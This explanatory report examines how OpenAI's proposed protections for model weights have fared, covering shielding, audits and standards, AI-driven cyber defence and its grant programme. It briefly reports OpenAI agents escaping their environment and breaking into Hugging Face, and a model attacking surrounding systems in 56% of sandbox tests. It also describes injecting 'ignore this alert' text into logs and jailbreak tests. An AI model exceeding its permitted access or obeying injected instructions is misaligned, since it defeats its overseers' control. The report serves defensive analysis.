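The draft's shielding requirements go far beyond commercial practice. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a spy may be able to use to reconstruct data. The draft therefore requires shielded rooms and, for machines that process the most sensitive models, shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection of this kind outside classified sites. Thiergart and colleagues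 are themselves unsure whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

They list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as a contributor, but caution that this doesn't imply endorsement. A staff profile published by the research programme MATS says that the SL5 team is building prototypes of mock data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. The profile doesn't name the companies, and a mock site can test a design but doesn't protect any real weights.

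The US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST has started work on them. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published in July 2026, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate effort. The agenda for a NIST workshop that same month (NIST, 2026) included a talk by Luis Cosio, a co-author of the SL5 draft, on "AI705", which adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres.

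In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* urged the government to go further by setting federal minimum standards for physical security and designating AI data centres as critical infrastructure. Companies are already building the sites that would have to meet such standards, and the walls and shielding will be among the hardest parts to change later.

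## Audits and standards for AI infrastructure

OpenAI's fourth proposed measure was to audit AI infrastructure, because a developer that rents machines can't inspect every lock, login and firewall that protects its model weights. The developer needs evidence from the provider, preferably checked by someone independent. OpenAI expected existing security standards to keep applying and new ones to be added for AI.

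Several of the new standards for AI infrastructure mention model weights, but most standards that do so leave developers to test their own compliance. The standards that outsiders routinely check companies against rarely mention weights. OpenAI's certificates cover the products it sells, but it has not publicly named a compliance scheme for the research environment where it develops unreleased models.

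### What an audit produces

SOC 2 is a type of report that American accountants write about a company's controls. Suppose an infrastructure provider states that its engineers need a manager's approval before they log in to a customer's machine. The auditor gets a list of the year's logins, picks 25, and asks for the approval for each one. The report describes the control, the test and the result, including any missing approvals. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

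The auditor judges the controls against general criteria for security, availability, confidentiality and similar goals. The provider chooses its own controls to meet these criteria, which don't mention model weights. A company that rents machines from another provider can leave that provider's controls out of its own report, so a careful customer may have to read both reports.

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 27001, an accredited body checks that the company has a system for finding and managing security risks, then returns each year to check it again. The certificate states which services the system covers, but customers usually learn less about individual tests from it than from a SOC 2 report.

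NIST mostly publishes guidance and doesn't certify companies, but other programmes base audits on its guidance. FedRAMP, for example, uses NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to assess cloud services for US government agencies.

In all these cases, the scope of the audit matters more than the certificate itself, because a certificate for a provider's payroll service, for example, is no evidence about its GPU clusters.

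### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

OpenAI named two efforts that might produce standards for AI, including the AI Safety Initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body. OpenAI had a seat on the initiative's executive committee.

In July 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released the AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary list of 243 controls with separate guidance for infrastructure operators, model providers and others. The current version has 247. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) includes "model weights protection" among the subjects of its 13 Model Security controls.

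The instructions for auditors support only part of that claim. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), developers should regularly compute hashes of their saved models and sign the models cryptographically. This reveals whether someone has altered the weights, but not whether someone has stolen a copy, because copying a file doesn't change its hash. None of the 13 controls specifies who may read the weights.

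Other parts of the matrix partly fill this gap. Auditors should confirm that logs record access to weights, that the developer can detect unauthorised attempts to decrypt model parameters, and that independent audits cover the environments where the developer trains its models.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* still need editing. One control requires companies to give AI agents access only to the tools they need, which is relevant to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But the five checks under that control are about consent and identity mapping, so an auditor could complete them all without examining what any agent can access.

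Companies can show that they follow the matrix through the STAR for AI programme. For Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire, which now has 320 questions, and no outsider audits the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance also offers automated scoring of the answers, according to its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

Level 2 has become more demanding since it launched in November 2025. At launch, a company needed a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and a completed questionnaire about the matrix, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. An outside body audited how the company managed AI, but software scored the questionnaire. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft, whose cloud hosts OpenAI's research, and the software company Zendesk as the first to qualify.

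An accredited body now extends a company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to include the matrix, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* explains. Companies can also use a SOC 2 audit. This is an improvement, but a developer comparing two Level 2 providers should ask when and how each qualified.

### NIST's guidance and ISO/IEC 42001

The other effort OpenAI named was an AI supplement to NIST's guidance on secure software development. NIST published the final version, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. It recommends protecting model weights from unauthorised access and modification, and suggests measures such as encryption, approval by several people and air-gapped environments where the risk justifies them.

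SP 800-218A is more explicit about model weights than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, but it covers only the development of models, not their deployment or operation. It therefore largely doesn't apply to a provider whose machines only serve finished models. The guidance is voluntary and has no certification, though a customer could write its recommendations into a contract.

NIST has since started two broader projects. Its Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its planned control overlays adapt SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI, including the work of AI developers. The overlays could be more useful to auditors because NIST already publishes procedures for testing the controls in SP 800-53. Neither project imposes requirements on private companies or provides for outside testing.

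Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a process for identifying and managing the risks of the company's AI systems. A certified company might list theft of model weights as a risk and assign someone to handle it, but the standard doesn't require encryption.

Bregkou compares the Controls Matrix with several of these documents. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 59% of the matrix's controls, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI fully cover 7%. The 7% figure reflects only those two NIST documents. Bregkou explains that NIST designed them for managing risk and left infrastructure security to catalogues such as SP 800-53. The comparison doesn't include SP 800-218A.

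### Laws and the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. Bregkou writes that the Act doesn't prescribe infrastructure security, but this is true only of the details, which the Act leaves open.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its security chapter, signatories should protect unreleased model parameters, including weights, by encrypting them, restricting physical access to data centres and commissioning independent security reviews. They should also use confidential computing with attested hardware, if available. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

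OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the code. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption at rest and in transit, monitoring, approval by several people and inspections of the buildings. It doesn't list encryption in use, the subject of the first measure OpenAI proposed in 2024. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may use confidential computing without mentioning it, though the framework was an obvious place to report it.

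The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not to have an outsider test that security.

Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord of September 2026 both deal with external audits of AI developers. The accord, which OpenAI and five other companies signed, is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. Either measure would help protect model weights only if auditors examined the machines that hold them as well as the company's risk-management procedures.

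| Instrument | Who must comply | Does it name weights? | Does an outsider test the controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Nobody by law; customers often ask for it | No | Yes, an independent auditor |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Nobody by law; customers often ask for it | No | Yes, an accredited body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody by law | Not specifically | Yes, but mainly the management process |
| AI Controls Matrix | Nobody by law | Yes, mostly in the checks on logs | Only at STAR Level 2 |
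| NIST SP 800-218A | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes | No |
| EU code | Developers that sign it | Yes | It asks for independent reviews |
| California's act | Large frontier developers | Yes | Not required |

### Can a provider's engineer read the weights?

The differences are clearest for a single control. Suppose a developer wants assurance that none of its provider's engineers can read its weights.

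The Controls Matrix has the most detailed checks on the engineers. The provider should separate the roles of engineers, support staff and customers, restrict and log "root" access (full control of a machine), and grant powerful roles only for a limited time. The auditor also checks that the provider separates access to data from access to encryption keys. An engineer who manages the disks would then need a colleague's help to decrypt the files on them.

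Customers can also take part in granting high-risk access, but only "where applicable", and a risk assessment determines which roles are high-risk. A developer's contract with the provider should therefore classify any role with access to the developer's weights as high-risk.

These checks establish whether the provider controls its engineers' access, but an approved engineer with root access may still be able to copy the weights from an ordinary server's memory. OpenAI's wording allows for this, since it wanted to keep out "unauthorized" engineers.

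| Instrument | What a reviewer would check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A sample of logins against the provider's stated rules | An approved engineer copies the weights |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the provider manages privileged access | The same, and the customer sees few details of the tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has assessed the risk and assigned it to someone | No technical barrier exists |
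| AI Controls Matrix | Separate roles, time limits, logs and the customer's approval | An approved engineer copies the weights |
| NIST SP 800-218A | The developer's own protection of weights during development | An engineer copies them after deployment |
| EU code | Attested hardware or an equivalent measure | A technician attacks the hardware |

The EU code is the only instrument in the table that calls for a technical barrier between the weights and whoever controls the machine. RAND recommends similar technology in its control lists, but these are guidance for AI developers and don't provide an auditor. RAND specifically calls for encrypting weights at rest and in transit, and its *Baseline Security Controls* adds a secure enclave for data during processing.

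### Replacing samples with continuous evidence

Audits commonly rely on samples, which can miss rare violations. Suppose a provider's engineers log in to customers' machines 5,000 times in a year, and five of those logins have no approval. Any one of the five may be enough to steal a model's weights. An auditor who checks 25 logins at random has about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one of the five, and checking 60 raises the chance to about 6%.

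The auditor also samples only the logins on the list, so even checking all 5,000 would not reveal an engineer who got in without leaving a record. The report may arrive long after the violation. If an unapproved login happened in the first week of a 12-month audit period, the customer would read about it at least a year later.

With attestation, each server has to send a report before it receives the decryption key, so a developer can get evidence from every machine. If 1,000 servers did this once a day and the key broker kept every report, the developer would have 365,000 records after a year, and a program could check each one as it arrived.

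Attestation would also let auditors check whether a machine is running in a mode that should prevent the host's administrators from reading the weights, regardless of who approved their logins. An audit of logins shows only whether engineers followed the rules for access.

The evidence is continuous only if the developer keeps requesting it after start-up, because a months-old report is poor evidence of a server's current state.

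An attestation report can't reveal a memory probe like the one in TEE.fail. It also doesn't show who can change the broker's policy, who else has a copy of the key, or whether the provider shredded its old disks. An auditor can check those by interviewing staff and examining records. For disks, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to sample disposal requests and review certificates of destruction.

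A sensible audit would therefore examine the key broker and the people who run it instead of sampling the state of machines. Auditors would need to verify that the broker rejects a bad machine, for instance by presenting it with one. None of the checks on engineers' access in the CSA's guidelines for cloud providers includes such a test.

A developer can also use its contracts to obtain better records. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to create and keep audit records for all the systems and networks they use to deliver their services. These records can help OpenAI investigate an incident, provided the supplier's staff can't alter them.

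### What OpenAI's certificates cover

OpenAI has many of the usual certificates. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, including the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding assistant Codex. Each is in at least two of three programmes (SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701), and six are in all three. Two other products, for government customers, have FedRAMP authorisation.

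OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to its *Trust Portal*. Only users who log in can read the report, so the public can't see which controls the auditors tested or whether any failed. OpenAI has moved from six-month to 12-month audit periods. The change gives customers "a longer, more comprehensive assessment window", but they wait longer for each report.

OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 system has the broadest scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says it covers consumer and business products and models. The same page says the Cloud Security Alliance's registry has "evaluated" OpenAI's products. This overstates the review, because OpenAI is at Level 1, which is a self-assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) shows only the general cloud questionnaire, listed in April 2024, and no AI questionnaire.

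These audits may well help protect the weights of models that customers already use, because the API runs on machines that hold those weights. They are weaker evidence that the weights of unreleased models are secure. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "exploring compliance regimes" for its research environment. It was considering adding custom controls to existing standards because it regarded protecting weights as a "bespoke security problem".

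No such scheme appears in OpenAI's February 2025 update on its commitments, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* or in the July 2026 list of products. The update mentions penetration tests and a bug bounty for training environments, so outsiders test them, but OpenAI names no standard for judging the results. In the framework, OpenAI cites SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 as assurance of the security of its frontier models. Some of the controls those audits test, such as staff screening, may protect research too. But the published audit scopes describe products, and OpenAI doesn't explain how far they extend to research.

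The agents' first escape in May 2026 and the alert that staff set aside in June both fell within the latest SOC 2 period. But research clusters are not on the list of audited products, so a customer could receive a clean report for that period without learning about either event.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines already include training environments in the scope of audits, and an outside party would assess the controls under STAR Level 2, so OpenAI would no longer have to invent an audit scheme from scratch. It would still need custom rules on who can read the model weights.

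## AI for cyber defence and OpenAI's grant programme

OpenAI's fifth measure, proposed in 2024, was to use AI models to defend networks. The company argued that AI could "level the playing field between attackers and defenders", since defenders collect more security records than they can read and many organisations can't afford a sophisticated security programme. It invited people with research on any of its measures to apply to its Cybersecurity Grant Program, then about a year old.

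OpenAI has since turned the fifth measure, AI for cyber defence, into a line of products. On 1 September 2026 it classed its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cyber capability, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Two days later it promised defenders $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support. The grant programme also grew but moved away from the other measures. Only one of the projects OpenAI named in its 2024 update concerns trusted computing, and that project's method protects less than a confidential GPU does.

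### What a model does for a security team

Much security work starts with logs, which are computers' records of logins, connections and file accesses. Suppose a company's monitoring tools raise 20,000 alerts a day, four of which point to real intruders, and its ten analysts can check 50 each, or 2.5% of the total. If they choose at random, they will usually miss all four. A model can read all 20,000. If it correctly dismisses 98% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the real alerts, the analysts get about 400 alerts, which they have time to check, and on most days these include all four real ones.

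OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person gets involved. He doesn't say how often it dismisses a real one, which is the figure that matters most. An intruder can try to raise that figure by putting instructions to ignore the alert in text that ends up in the log, such as a username.

Sorting alerts also leaves open how to respond to them. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite an alert. Brockman says that OpenAI is connecting more alerts to limited automatic responses, but that people still make the decisions with the greatest impact.

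Models can also help write and check access rules. In 2024, OpenAI's AccessManager used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles for researchers, and its models now search for accounts with too many rights and for small weaknesses that an attacker could chain together. Brockman used a publicly available model to check his personal website for problems. It found 13 in about 15 minutes, including a missing setting that would have let someone forge emails from him, and fixed them in about an hour. He thought many were probably harmless by themselves. A static website is an easy case, but the example shows the kind of tedious work that people put off.

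### Finding and patching flaws

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that its "AI-driven security agents" were helping to detect and respond to threats, but it published no measurements. The first came that October with Aardvark, an agent that looks for flaws in software, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes four steps:

1. Aardvark reads all of a project's code and writes a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and where it is exposed.
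2. It checks each new change, or commit, against the rest of the code and the threat model. When a customer first connects a project, it also searches the project's history.
3. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, to find out whether an attacker could really use it.
4. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex writes a patch, Aardvark scans the patch, and a person decides whether to accept it.

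OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security in March 2026. It also set up Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' experts check the AI's findings before they reach the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software. All the results below come from OpenAI.

| Product and date | Result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark, October 2025 | Found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in test projects | How many false alarms it raised |
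| Codex Security, March 2026 | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 1.2 million commits over 30 days | How many findings were correct |
| Codex Security, March 2026 | False positives down by more than 50% during the trial | The rate before and after |
| Codex Security, April 2026 | Contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws | How many of its findings were still open |
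| Patch the Planet, late 2026 | 1,885 issues in 65 projects, 661 patches, 458 accepted | How many issues were false or duplicates |

The 92% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a tool that flagged every line of code would find 100% of the flaws. The March figures amount to nearly one serious finding per 100 commits, but OpenAI estimated in its Aardvark announcement that only about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. If both figures held for the same code, most bugs would be serious security flaws, which is implausible. The two samples probably differ, and some findings may be repeats, false alarms or flaws that were already in the code.

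Accepted patches are better evidence because people outside OpenAI judged them worth having. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. They have reason to be selective, as OpenAI reports that maintainers complained of too many low-quality vulnerability reports, which take time to rule out.

OpenAI also used the tool on its own code. In early internal use, it found a critical flaw in how one of OpenAI's systems kept tenants apart, and the security team patched this and other flaws within hours. The fifth measure, AI for cyber defence, thus helped with the second, tenant isolation. OpenAI didn't say which system had the flaw or whether the flaw could have exposed model weights.

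### The same skill in an attacker's hands

In its third step, Aardvark has to exploit a flaw to prove that it is real, and an attacker could use the same exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw). The intent behind a request can also be unclear. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone planning to break in.

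Astra made this problem more serious. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.

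Astra first scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI ran the ExploitBench tests with the access it gives to approved defenders, so they don't measure what an ordinary customer can get from Astra.

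The version for ordinary customers refuses much of this work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

Classifiers and account monitoring wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a copy of Astra's weights, and the thief could probably also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The fifth measure makes the other measures more important, because the weights of a model that is good at cyber defence are also useful for attacks. OpenAI listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its stricter controls in August, but didn't say whether the encryption covers weights in use.

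A defensive agent is a risk even to its owner, because it has to read the owner's code, settings and logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested this risk by giving models very hard hacking tasks alongside tempting ways to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from simulations. Brockman advises other companies to start cautiously, with an agent that can read old alerts but change nothing.

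### A head start for defenders

To address this ambiguity, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they do legitimate security work. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

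Daybreak followed in May. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* describes it as an attempt to deal with flaws while developers are still writing the software. It has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

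Defenders could benefit from having an AI model before attackers do. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and its owner and an attacker each have a tool that finds 92% of them, as Aardvark did in OpenAI's test. If the two tools miss flaws independently, there is a 78% chance that the attacker finds at least one that the owner missed. But if both use the same model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so an owner who gets the model early and fixes what it finds before the attacker has it leaves much less to discover.

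Brockman thinks time is short. He wrote in the summer of 2026 that companies had been releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with cyber skills only a few months behind those of the best models. In its open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI likewise asks organisations to use a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that defenders can repair their systems that quickly. Maintainers in Patch the Planet had accepted patches for about a quarter as many issues as the project had identified. Some of the remaining issues may not be real, but even an accepted patch protects nobody until users install it. A water utility may be unable to install a patch without interrupting the supply, and the open letter recommends other safeguards for such cases. Finding flaws faster than people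 can fix them may even help attackers if the reports leak.

Some critics doubt the emphasis on AI. A commentator quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* argued that the best defence would still be "nailing the fundamentals first". Brockman largely agrees, since he includes network isolation and limited access rights among OpenAI's priorities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used leaked credentials, which a company can replace without a Critical model.

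OpenAI's generosity is also open to question. Its $1 billion is for credits, access and training rather than cash, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out, and OpenAI announced it on the day it released Astra. OpenAI sells both the model and the protection, so it has an interest in describing the threat as urgent. However, the offer is aimed at the people who, according to the 2024 post, could not afford good security. It is for local governments, utilities, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers, whereas the first companies OpenAI listed in April 2026 as supporting its trusted-access programme included JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Cisco, which can afford good security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page says the $1 billion will cover six months. Attackers may have similar models by then, and these organisations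 will need to keep scanning after the subsidy ends.

Even approved defenders may find the strongest model awkward to use. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and it initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The system sometimes mistakes legitimate work for an attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a ChatGPT user may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. That could be a serious problem for a defender who has automated intrusion response.

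### A million dollars in steps of $10,000

OpenAI launched the $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, offering grants in increments of $10,000 as cash, API credits or an equivalent. OpenAI strongly preferred practical uses of AI in cyber defence, wanted grantees to share their results as widely as possible, and excluded "offensive-security projects". Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals.

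OpenAI suggested 16 project ideas. Most applied AI to jobs such as sorting incidents or patching code, but one was to "develop or improve confidential compute on GPUs". OpenAI was therefore offering to fund part of the first of its six measures 11 months before it published them.

OpenAI had received more than 600 applications to its Cybersecurity Grant Program by June 2024, when it described eight projects in *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024).

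| Type | Grantee | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI models | David Wagner's lab, UC Berkeley | Defending models against prompt injection, hidden instructions in the text a model reads |
| | Adam Breuer's lab, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from reconstructing private training data, without making the model slower or less accurate |
| Flaws in code and settings | Two labs at Boston University | Improving models' ability to find and fix flaws in code |
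| | Coguard | Finding badly configured software |
| Automated defence and testing | Alvaro Cardenas's group, UC Santa Cruz | Agents that respond to intruders by themselves |
| | MIT's computer science laboratory | Automating simulated attacks and hacking contests |
| Training | Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Workshops and free tools for journalists, students and investigators |
| Secure infrastructure | Mithril Security | Running models so that the service's administrators can't read users' data |

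The MIT project comes close to the offensive work that OpenAI excluded, since a simulated attack uses a real attacker's methods. OpenAI presumably accepted it because the attacks stay in a controlled setting. The exclusion is in tension with the May 2024 post, which asked for research into circumventing the measures it proposed and offered grants for work on "the concepts described above". It was therefore unclear whether the exclusion covered research on attacking a confidential GPU.

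By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, so fewer than 3% succeeded. OpenAI hasn't published the individual amounts, but if it spent the whole original fund on those projects, the average grant was about $36,000. A grant of that size can pay for a prototype or some student research, but not for a server with eight AI accelerators.

### What Mithril built

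Mithril Security, a start-up founded in Paris in 2021, began the project because defenders were reluctant to send sensitive records to an AI company. In *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI*, Huynh promised open-source software that would let users check what was running on a server before sending it data. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs were not yet available to Mithril, so it based the checks on Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips that record which software a computer has started.

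A TPM stores these records in registers that software can add to but can't rewrite during a session. When the computer loads a component, the TPM combines the component's hash with the register's old value:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. Each value depends on everything recorded before it, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the evidence of how it got in. The TPM puts the final values in a report called a quote and signs it with a key that never leaves the TPM.

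Mithril's system, BlindLlama-v2, puts a model into this scheme in four steps, as Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023) describes:

1. The developer prepares a small operating system with no remote login, and a separate disk that holds the serving software, the network rules and the model's weights.
2. The developer computes the values that the TPM should report for this software and gives them to the users' software.
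3. The developer starts the system on a rented Azure machine with an ordinary A100 GPU. The TPM records the firmware, the operating system and a hash covering the whole disk.
4. A user's software requests a quote, checks its signature and compares the values. If they match, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the machine.

Mithril's design deals well with the attack it was meant to stop, in which a dishonest Mithril employee changes the network rules so that the machine also sends users' questions to another server. The rules are part of the recorded software, so changing them changes the values, and the user's software won't connect.

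A dishonest Azure engineer who controls the hypervisor could copy the machine's memory while the model is answering. The recorded software would stay the same and the quote would remain correct, so the user would see nothing wrong. Millet writes in *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* that the TPM version has no memory encryption and suits people who trust their cloud provider. The TPM itself is virtual software supplied by the provider's hypervisor, so a dishonest provider could presumably make it report false values as well.

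| | BlindLlama-v2 | Confidential computing on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the machine | The cloud provider, through a virtual TPM | The CPU maker and NVIDIA, through keys in the chips |
| Does the report cover the GPU? | No, only the software and firmware of the virtual machine | Yes, including the GPU's firmware |
| Memory and transfers | Readable by whoever controls the hypervisor | Encrypted in the CPU's memory and on the link to the GPU; a firewall protects the GPU's memory |
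| Whom it keeps out | The AI service's own administrators | Also the cloud provider's remote administrators |
| Hardware | Any GPU | In 2024, an H100 with a suitable CPU |
| Loss of speed | None beyond that of an ordinary virtual machine | Usually under 5%, by Mithril's estimate |

OpenAI summarised the project's aim as sending data to AI providers "without any data exposure, even to administrators". The project protects data from the AI provider's administrators but not from the cloud provider's. Mithril calls its protected machine an "enclave", a word people often use for a trusted execution environment, but the machine doesn't meet the requirement in OpenAI's first measure to keep out the host.

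Mithril's instructions also do little to keep weights secret. The disk's hash reveals whether anyone has altered the weights, but the instructions don't include encrypting them or releasing a key after attestation. The examples use Llama 2 and GPT-2, which anyone can download, so secrecy was unnecessary. A developer with valuable weights would have to add both steps, and the cloud provider could still copy the weights from memory.

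The network rules have a smaller gap. Mithril intended only the model's answers to leave the machine, but the host's rules also allow outgoing DNS queries, which turn website names into addresses. Attackers have long hidden data in such queries. Stricter rules for individual containers should stop the model's own container from doing this, so an attacker would probably need a flaw elsewhere in the machine. Extracting a large model this way would be very slow, but a user's question would fit into a few queries.

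Even with these limits, Mithril appears to have built most of what it promised: the operating system, the measured start-up, support for Kubernetes and the software for users. It labelled the result a prototype and made the code public, but by April 2025 only 12 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, and no one had made a copy to develop further. Millet's *Mithril Security Summer Update* describes TPMs as a workaround from a time when no confidential GPU was available. Mithril later added support for H100s with AMD's SEV-SNP, which is much closer to OpenAI's first measure, but it had not released that version as open source when Millet compared the two.

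Mithril wanted to let security teams use AI without the AI company seeing their data, which also conflicts with how OpenAI now sells its cyber models. OpenAI wants to see how people use its most permissive models, and warned in April 2026 that it might restrict access for customers who don't let it keep records of their use. A security team may therefore have to choose between hiding its data from OpenAI and using OpenAI's best defensive model. Attested software that reported only signs of misuse might offer a compromise, but both sides would have to agree on what counts as misuse.

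### From infrastructure to API credits

Mithril created its project's public code repository in December 2023, before the May 2024 invitation, so the project doesn't show that the invitation worked. OpenAI's later requests are a better test. In March 2025, it named five priorities for new grants: patching software, keeping training data private, detecting and responding to advanced attackers, connecting AI with security tools, and protecting AI agents from attack.

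| Measure from May 2024 | Ideas for grants, June 2023 | Priorities, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI accelerators | Confidential computing on GPUs | None |
| Network and tenant isolation | None directly | None |
| Data-centre security | None | None |
| AI-specific audits | Comparing an organisation's controls with compliance rules | None |
| AI for cyber defence | Most of the list | Patching, detection and response, security tools |
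| Resilience and research | Threat models, but no offensive work | Protecting AI agents |

These priorities didn't exclude other topics, so OpenAI could still have funded a good hardware proposal. But the list it wrote ten months after publishing the six measures was further from them than the 2023 list had been. With the later list, OpenAI also introduced microgrants in the form of API credits, which are useful for testing whether a model can sort alerts but can't pay for a confidential GPU, a tamper sensor or time in a data centre.

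OpenAI went further in that direction in February 2026, when it committed $10 million in API credits through the programme, ten times the original fund. It wanted teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. An OpenAI notice, reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, describes the new focus as "large-scale deployment of our models". OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the first recipients as the software-security companies Socket and Semgrep and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits.

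This is a reasonable way to fix many flaws quickly, and experienced teams will probably get more from the credits than 1,000 beginners would. It has little to do with inventing new protections for model weights. It also has some business benefit for OpenAI, since recipients learn to build their work around its models.

OpenAI now reports results in more detail for the products than for the grants. It gives patch counts for Patch the Planet, but its 2026 announcements about the grant programme don't update the figure of 28 funded projects or list what those projects produced. Of the eight projects it described in 2024, Mithril's was the only one for which it pointed readers to both public code and a technical paper.

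The programme remains open to other ideas. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* mentions "thousands of applications" in earlier rounds and offers a choice between a full research grant and API credits. Continuing Mithril's work on confidential GPUs would require the full grant.

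## Layered defences and research into breaking them

In its sixth measure, OpenAI assumed that any of the other five could fail. It therefore wanted overlapping controls, research into getting around them, and staff practised enough to stop an attack in progress.

Overlapping controls help most when they fail for different reasons. This is hard to arrange because the controls around model weights tend to depend on the same login system, chip maker or administrators. In July 2026, outside researchers used a flaw in a shared login to get from OpenAI's public discussion forum to its private code. Since 2024, OpenAI has disclosed several kinds of tests of its defences, but few of their results.

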